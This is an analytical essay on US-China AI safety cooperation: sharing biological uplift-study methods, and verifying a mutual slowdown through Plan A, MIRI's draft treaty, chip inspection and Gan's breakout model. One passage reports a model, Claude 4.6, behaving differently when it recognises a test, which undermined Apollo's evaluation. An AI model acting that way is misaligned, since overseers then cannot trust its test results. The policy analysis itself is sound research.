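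Knight and Singer's rule works better for tests than for safeguards. They would discuss safeguards outside a model, such as filters that block dangerous answers, but nothing that reveals how a developer builds the model itself. Yet anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter. Bengio and colleagues report that the safeguard hardest for users to remove is taking dangerous material out of the data before training. So the safeguards Knight and Singer would share most freely are the least effective for open-weight models, the kind most Chinese companies publish. An exception for methods of filtering biological data out of training data would probably be worth the small loss of secrecy.

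*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls the third design "AI safety in parallel". Each country would test its models and restrain its companies for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. Talks would help each side do this better and let it see roughly what the other was doing. Otherwise, Sheehan argues, each country's leaders will assume that the other has given up on safety in order to win.

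Sheehan also argues that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans should probably want even an adversary to use it. Nobody can measure safety and capability that precisely, but the reasoning is sound. If American companies already use the technique, sharing it gives only China the 2% gain, while both countries benefit from a lower risk of a Chinese accident that crosses borders. The answer would change if the 2% gain were in hacking or weapons design, so officials would need to consider which abilities improve as well as by how much.

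At a Brookings event in October, Sheehan named tests for loss of control as a good subject for the two countries to discuss, including how to test a model that behaves differently once it recognises a test (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). Both countries face this problem. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that Apollo couldn't treat its good behaviour as reliable evidence. A laboratory could warn a rival that test results may be misleading without revealing how to build a better model. Sheehan thinks information should also flow from China to the US, because American officials could learn from the administrative side of China's four years of making companies register and test their models.

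Sheehan leaves binding agreements for later and would leave the talks if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety cooperation for chips. The talks wouldn't depend on trust, because experts can often tell from a detailed conversation whether the other side has thought hard about a danger. But a government can understand a risk and still decide to take it. Sheehan accepts that working in parallel may not be enough.

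A single meeting could follow all three designs. Scott Bessent's plan to exchange good practices for testing models before release fits any of them. The weakness of all three is that they leave the export controls off the agenda, which gives Chinese officials less reason to send their best people.

### A test for help with biological weapons

Sharing safety work on biological weapons would be useful because both countries fear them, but it is the hardest case because a careless exchange could spread the knowledge it was meant to contain. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of their models helping with such weapons, and that others are close to releasing similar models with open weights. They also think a major attack using AI may be possible within months or years.

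The most informative test is an uplift study, which measures how much more people can do with an AI model than without it. Researchers choose a harmless laboratory task that needs some of the same skills as making a pathogen. They randomly assign beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet and the model, then compare how many in each group succeed. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the developer strengthens the model's safeguards or delays its release.

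Most of what American and Chinese experts could show each other follows from Knight and Singer's rule and from Bucknall and colleagues' warnings about elicitation and specialist knowledge. The entries on thresholds and results are judgements that go a little further than those sources.

| Part of the test | Show it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The question: does the model help more than the internet does? | Yes | It reveals nothing, and the two countries have tended to ask different questions |
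| Number of participants, comparison group, statistics | Yes | This is ordinary scientific method |
| Laboratory safety rules | Yes | An accident during a test would harm everyone |
| The harmless stand-in task | Yes, after biologists review it | A task too close to the real one would teach the real one |
| The threshold, as a difference in success rates | Yes | Each side learns when the other would act |
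| The overall result | Usually | It gives a warning without instructions |
| Which steps the model helped with most | No | It would tell an attacker which model to use, and for what |
| Questions and answers about real pathogens | No | They amount to a guide to the hard parts |
| Prompts that get the most help from the model | No | They would work outside the test as well |

Even the parts of a safety test that both sides can show each other, such as the number of participants, can help prevent mistakes. In an invented example, a laboratory puts 40 people in each group, and 10% succeed with the internet alone while 25% succeed with the model. The model seems to add 15 percentage points, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to 31. With 200 people in each group, the range narrows to roughly 8 to 22. The same arithmetic applies to any such test. If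 an American or Chinese laboratory explained this to the other, the other would avoid declaring a dangerous model safe because of a small study, and neither would have revealed anything about biology.

The two sides should also agree on what to test. A tester who treats biology as forbidden content checks whether a chatbot refuses to answer. But a model could refuse every direct question about weapons and still help a beginner with dozens of innocent-looking steps. Only an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people do a task, would catch that.

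Each country could also run its own secret test on the other's models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a similar exercise in 2025, in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal tests on the other's public models without having to hand the tests over. American testers can already download most Chinese models, but Chinese testers can't download the leading American ones, and Washington limits the most capable version of Mythos to approved American users.

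Bad test results are hard to report. If American officials said a Chinese model gave dangerous help but wouldn't show the prompts, Chinese officials might suspect an attempt to discredit a competitor. If the Americans showed the prompts, they would reveal the most sensitive part of the test. A secure computing environment could run one side's questions on the other side's model and release only the score. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that such a system can keep test data private. Both sides would still have to trust that the equipment had no backdoors, the same danger that made infrastructure one of the riskier areas.

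Testing each other's models is of limited use because a foreign tester who finds a danger in an open-weight model after its publication is already too late. Before publication, only the developer and people it invites can test the model, and a Chinese company is very unlikely to invite Americans. The United States therefore has a strong reason to help Chinese laboratories run good tests themselves, and it can safely show them enough of an uplift study to give them most of what they need to start.

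## Could a mutual slowdown be checked, and would it last?

Comparing tests helps each country notice a dangerous model but doesn't stop either from building one. Under the most demanding proposals, the United States and China would both slow or stop the development of more capable AI, and each would need to verify that the other was complying. A secret advance by either side is called a breakout, and the response window is the time the other side has to respond before the breakout becomes decisive.

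### Plan A, step by step

The most detailed of these proposals comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit run by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on July 9, 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which announced it, presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. It is a story, told year by year, in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains how it works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), and Gan gives the main dates:

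1. In 2029 the two countries agree not to race to superintelligence, and each declares how much computing power it has.
2. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies can design or make these, so inspectors at the factories can see where the chips go.
3. They track down existing chips through sales records and the huge amounts of electricity that data centres use. The authors think this would find 98.5% of them.
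4. They move the chips into data centres that both sides audit, with equipment that shows what the chips are doing. Companies may train large models nowhere else.
5. In the early 2030s companies keep improving their models, up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. They publish their research, but customers' conversations stay private.
6. In 2035 everyone pauses at AI that matches the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs, confined to guarded data centres, work on how to make superintelligence safe.
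7. Development restarts in 2040 if that work has succeeded. If it hasn't, the pause can continue.

Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, which would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous each year. Kokotajlo says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be one month away by 2033. Under Plan A, each country could therefore disable the other's newer data centres. The chips might need a regular code from the rival to keep working. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could seize them without bombing the owner's home territory. This is a negotiated version of the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described.

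Alexander gives three reasons not to simply pause for 50 years. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse within a few decades. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might succeed after more than ten years. And chips and algorithms keep improving, so eventually a university's computers could train a dangerous model, and nobody could inspect every computer that powerful.

The people who wrote the plan don't expect it to happen. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that they individually put the chance at 3% to 15%, and that they see a 48% chance of such an agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. 80,000 Hours gives a slightly higher range, 5% to 20%, for the plan or something like it. Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15% even if governments adopted the plan.

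### A stricter draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants no one to build superintelligence until people know how to control it, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt AI progress now rather than manage it for another decade. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither.

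The treaty's upper limit would stop anyone from training another model on the scale of R1, which surprised Washington in January 2025 and took DeepSeek about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train. The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 5 × 10^14 calculations a second, 16 of them would need two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one.

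| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Continues under a rising ceiling until 2035 | Stops at once |
| Length of the pause | About five years | As long as necessary, perhaps decades |
| Research on better algorithms | Companies publish it | Governments forbid it |
| Response to cheating | The rival can disable newer data centres | Diplomacy and sanctions, then stronger ways to disrupt the project |

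The two plans differ most on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run below 10^22 operations, which nobody would check, could produce a model as good as a 10^24 run produces today. Some advances come much faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was alone worth about two years of ordinary progress. A limit on computing power that ignored algorithms would therefore soon do little to limit what models can do.

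Kokotajlo would rather have companies publish their discoveries, because other people could then spot dangerous work quickly. He also hopes companies will put less effort into finding better algorithms if they can't keep them secret. But publication would also help a hidden project. The alternative, a ban on research into better algorithms, would require governments to police what scientists think about.

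### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres were doing what their owners said, and that there were no undeclared ones. The first job is much easier. Chips are expensive physical objects, and training a frontier model takes many thousands of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method that needs no new technology, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave.

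Timed signals could also help to prove where chips are. A trusted computer would send a chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. This would make many inspection visits unnecessary, as long as nobody had tampered with the chip or copied its secret key.

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists what inspectors could check now or soon. They could determine how much computing power a developer has, roughly where it is, and how the developer divides it between training and running models. They could also check where training data came from and whether the developer followed its own safety procedures. Power use offers a rough test of some of this, since an idle data centre wouldn't draw hundreds of megawatts.

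Totals like these can mislead. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* casts doubt on whether checking only the size of a training run, or the share of chips used for training, would be enough. Much modern training consists of having a model attempt thousands of problems and then adjusting it to favour the successful attempts. Making those attempts looks much like answering customers' questions, so a developer could truthfully report that 90% of its chips were running a finished model while using the answers to train the next one.

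Inspectors would therefore need to sample the work itself. They could rerun randomly chosen pieces on equipment they trusted and check whether the results matched the developer's records. If 1% of the work were forbidden training and inspectors reran 300 pieces, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one forbidden piece. That calculation assumes the records cover everything the chips did, and it is hard to make sure they do.

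An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concludes that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. They could check compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building special monitoring hardware. According to 80,000 Hours, the first equipment for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. But the equipment isn't ready, and Friedman notes that by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, core work on inspections and reliable reporting has not started or is behind schedule.

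**Hidden sites.** Inspecting the data centres a government declares doesn't prove that it has no others. The AI Futures Project considered a case in which China builds a secret project under a hydroelectric dam, using smuggled chips. The site has the computing power of about 500,000 H100s, or 0.25% of the world's total in the scenario. The AI Futures Project gives it a less than 10% chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win.

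That estimate depends on progress needing enormous computing power. Kokotajlo argues that if a small hidden site could reach superintelligence in two years, today's big companies could do it in months, so the present race would be even more frightening than the agreement. This is a fair argument for preferring the agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreement would be safe, because the big companies would have stopped at the ceiling while the hidden site carried on.

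Better algorithms are even harder to detect because they leave no physical trace. MIRI proposes using spies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for a government to keep track of. AI that can do research would weaken this method, since inspectors can't question AI systems they don't know about. Scher and colleagues want to halt AI development before AI can automate it, because such AI could find more efficient algorithms fast enough to make up for limits on chips.

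### Reassuring a rival without arming it

Any check on a slowdown also reveals information to the rival. An inspector who counts chips learns how much AI a country could use in a war and where to aim a missile. One who reads training code can copy the best ideas. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because an inspection open enough to reassure one side may expose secrets that weaken the other.

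Suppose openness to inspection is scored from 0 to 100. Washington needs 60 to be confident that Beijing isn't cheating, and Beijing thinks anything above 40 would endanger it. No agreement is possible, even if both governments want one. Good monitoring equipment could help by reporting only whether a data centre has broken a rule, and Washington might then accept 35. But Beijing would have to trust the equipment, and a device inside every Chinese data centre would be a good place to hide a backdoor.

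Under Plan A there would be few civilian research secrets left to steal, because companies would already have published them. That would make inspection easier, but the United States would give up much of its lead. Publication would help less with inspecting military work. Friedman doubts that China's political system could accept independent audits and truthful disclosure of projects linked to its armed forces. The Pentagon would probably be almost as reluctant. An agreement could exempt military data centres, but then each side would wonder what was inside the other's.

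### How long would there be to react?

Even good inspectors might find a breakout too late. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long a country would have. In the model, a leader and a follower both advance, the follower partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower soon has less left to copy, so it slows down as it gets closer.

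Gan takes from the AI Futures Project the assumption that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a halted leader. This is consistent with a follower initially getting about four fifths of its progress from the leader. If copying initially contributes u times as much as the follower's own research, and both work at a steady pace, catching up takes (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u times as long as the lead. When u is 3.9, it takes twice as long. The earlier example, in which an eight-month lead allowed eight months of safety work, left out this longer catch-up time, so a slowdown by the United States alone might allow somewhat more time than that.

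Now suppose that both countries pause. The follower stays six months behind, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles every year. A secret project launched later can therefore catch up sooner:

- 12 months, if it starts when the pause begins
- 8.61 months, if it starts a year into the pause
- 5.74 months, if it starts two years in

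The leader would see the same gap throughout while losing more than half of its response window.

To find out when this would break an agreement, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country breaks out unanswered, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the breakout in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Breaking out no longer beats keeping the pause once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%, because the expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or roughly 2.5.

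In Gan's model, neither country would pay more than 1.5 for inspections, because that is how much more a pause is worth to it than a race. At the prices Gan assumes, this would buy enough inspection to find a continuing breakout after 18 months on average, with a 32% chance of finding it within 6.89 months, the critical response window. If a follower could catch up in less time than that, deterring it would cost more than the agreement was worth. In the main example, the catch-up time falls below this window 18.9 months into the pause.

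| Case | Catch-up time needed for deterrence | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | 13.79 months | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 7.89 months | 14.8 |
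| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 months | 10.9 |

Doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start, because a follower that needs 12 months is already too fast. Halving it would let the agreement hold for almost all of the three-year pause in Gan's example. By month 31.8, so little of the pause would be left that the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed. Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both countries.

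At the lowest level of inspection that deters a breakout, a country that tried one anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much inspection, a burden of about 5.2 when neither country would accept more than 1.5. Deterrence would therefore do little to reassure a government that feared its rival was reckless rather than calculating.

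Cooperation is harder to sustain when the countries are nearly equal. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would work under the main example's other assumptions. If the countries also had equally capable AI, whichever one broke the agreement would take the lead immediately. Cooperation would then be possible only if winning required a fairly long lead. It could last until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead were needed, but could never start if six months were enough.

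This complicates Plan A, in which companies publish their research and other countries catch up before a five-year pause begins. Its kill switches would address the cause by removing the computing power built up since the deal, but they can't switch off hidden chips. Limiting chip production would slow Gan's clock more directly. Scher and colleagues considered going further and dismantling existing chips and factories, after which a breakout might take a decade or more. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI.

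The model's dates deserve very little weight, because Gan chose the payoffs and the inspection cost as illustrations and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The model uses a fixed 12-month window for the leader's own breakout, although the leader's computing power would be growing too. It also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. If finishing first were what mattered, the follower's breakout might not be decisive, because in the main example the leader still reaches expert-level AI first after restarting.

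The danger that gives both countries a reason to pause can also make cheating harder to punish. The payoffs above assume a 40% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, but when Gan simulates both countries racing at full speed, the chance is 80%. At that risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter the rival. Safety research gradually makes the threat believable, and at the usual inspection cost, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

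The direction of the results is more reliable than the dates. If computing power grows during a pause, a lead of the same size leaves less time to respond, though cheaper inspections or a faster response help offset this. Even then, an agreement makes restraint possible but not certain, because mutual racing is also a stable outcome.

### Companies, other countries and the terms of the deal

A president can't simply order American companies into such a plan. Friedman points out that companies own the laboratories and data centres, that Congress writes the laws and approves spending, and that a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Kokotajlo now accepts part of this criticism. He told 80,000 Hours that the plan should perhaps have begun with American rules, followed by an invitation to China to match them.

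One such rule would make frontier companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and training. Kokotajlo guesses that this would slow American progress by a quarter or a half, and Chinese progress with it. The group published tentative proposals for domestic rules in August, and Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on September 30, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026). Starting with domestic rules avoids the inspection problem at first, but Americans would have to act before they know what China will do.

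Other countries would be a smaller problem at first than later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country's developers would reach the frontier in perhaps two years. They propose offering other countries security and access to permitted AI, and imposing sanctions on any that refused. Alexander also thinks no third country could do much alone. But the two powers would depend on some of those countries to enforce the deal. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and would have to let Chinese inspectors into its most important factories while Beijing claims the island as its own. Friedman adds that South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union would want something in return for their help.

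The two governments would also have to agree on who gains. Friedman argues that Washington would find it hardest to accept the parts of Plan A that would attract Beijing, such as American algorithms and time to catch up. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The Baruch Plan of 1946 ran into a similar problem. Alexander answers that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it, and that an American president who feared an uncontrolled superintelligence would be willing to give up the lead. This depends on the president already having that fear. Officials who think the worst dangers are remote would see the same deal as giving away an advantage for nothing.

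A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog suggested that China could sign an agreement, run a secret project, and benefit from slowing America down even if the project failed. But China's own companies would also have to slow down, under American inspection, so this strategy would make sense only if Beijing cared much more about holding back the United States than about its own progress.

Friedman also worries about the data centres that each country would leave within the other's reach. If a false alarm convinced Beijing that Washington was about to disable its chips, Beijing might strike first or rush to use the chips before it lost them. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because each side can hide enough missiles to survive an attack, whereas these data centres would be deliberately left vulnerable.

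### What the talks would have to deliver first

Before a pause could be more than a slogan, officials from the two countries would have to settle several practical matters:

1. **Where to stop.** A ceiling on capability needs a test that both sides accept, and Rendall and colleagues warn that such assessments are often imprecise. A limit on computing power is easier to measure but becomes outdated as algorithms improve.
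2. **What each side has.** They would need to exchange a count of chips and large data centres, which each could compare with its own intelligence.
3. **What inspection costs and reveals.** Each could open one civilian data centre for a trial, much as American and Soviet teams measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988. In Gan's model, the cost of inspection can decide whether a pause lasts nearly three years or never starts.
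4. **How to answer a suspected breakout.** They would have to decide who judges the evidence and how soon the other country may restart. With Gan's numbers, each of the first two months of delay in restarting takes about four months off the life of the agreement.
5. **Who can bind the companies.** Each government would need laws that let inspectors in and that the next government was likely to keep.

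The two governments have announced no work on any of these. Scott Bessent's plan to exchange good practices for testing models could lead to the first. The incident channel covers only a small part of the fourth. Friedman and MIRI disagree about the end goal, but both would start with limited steps that build confidence.

Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, before the agreement in Plan A begins. Alexander, who has recommended grants to groups building the monitoring equipment, thinks the equipment would take one to two years to get ready. If both estimates are right, engineers would have to start testing it in 2027, probably before either government had decided it wanted a pause.
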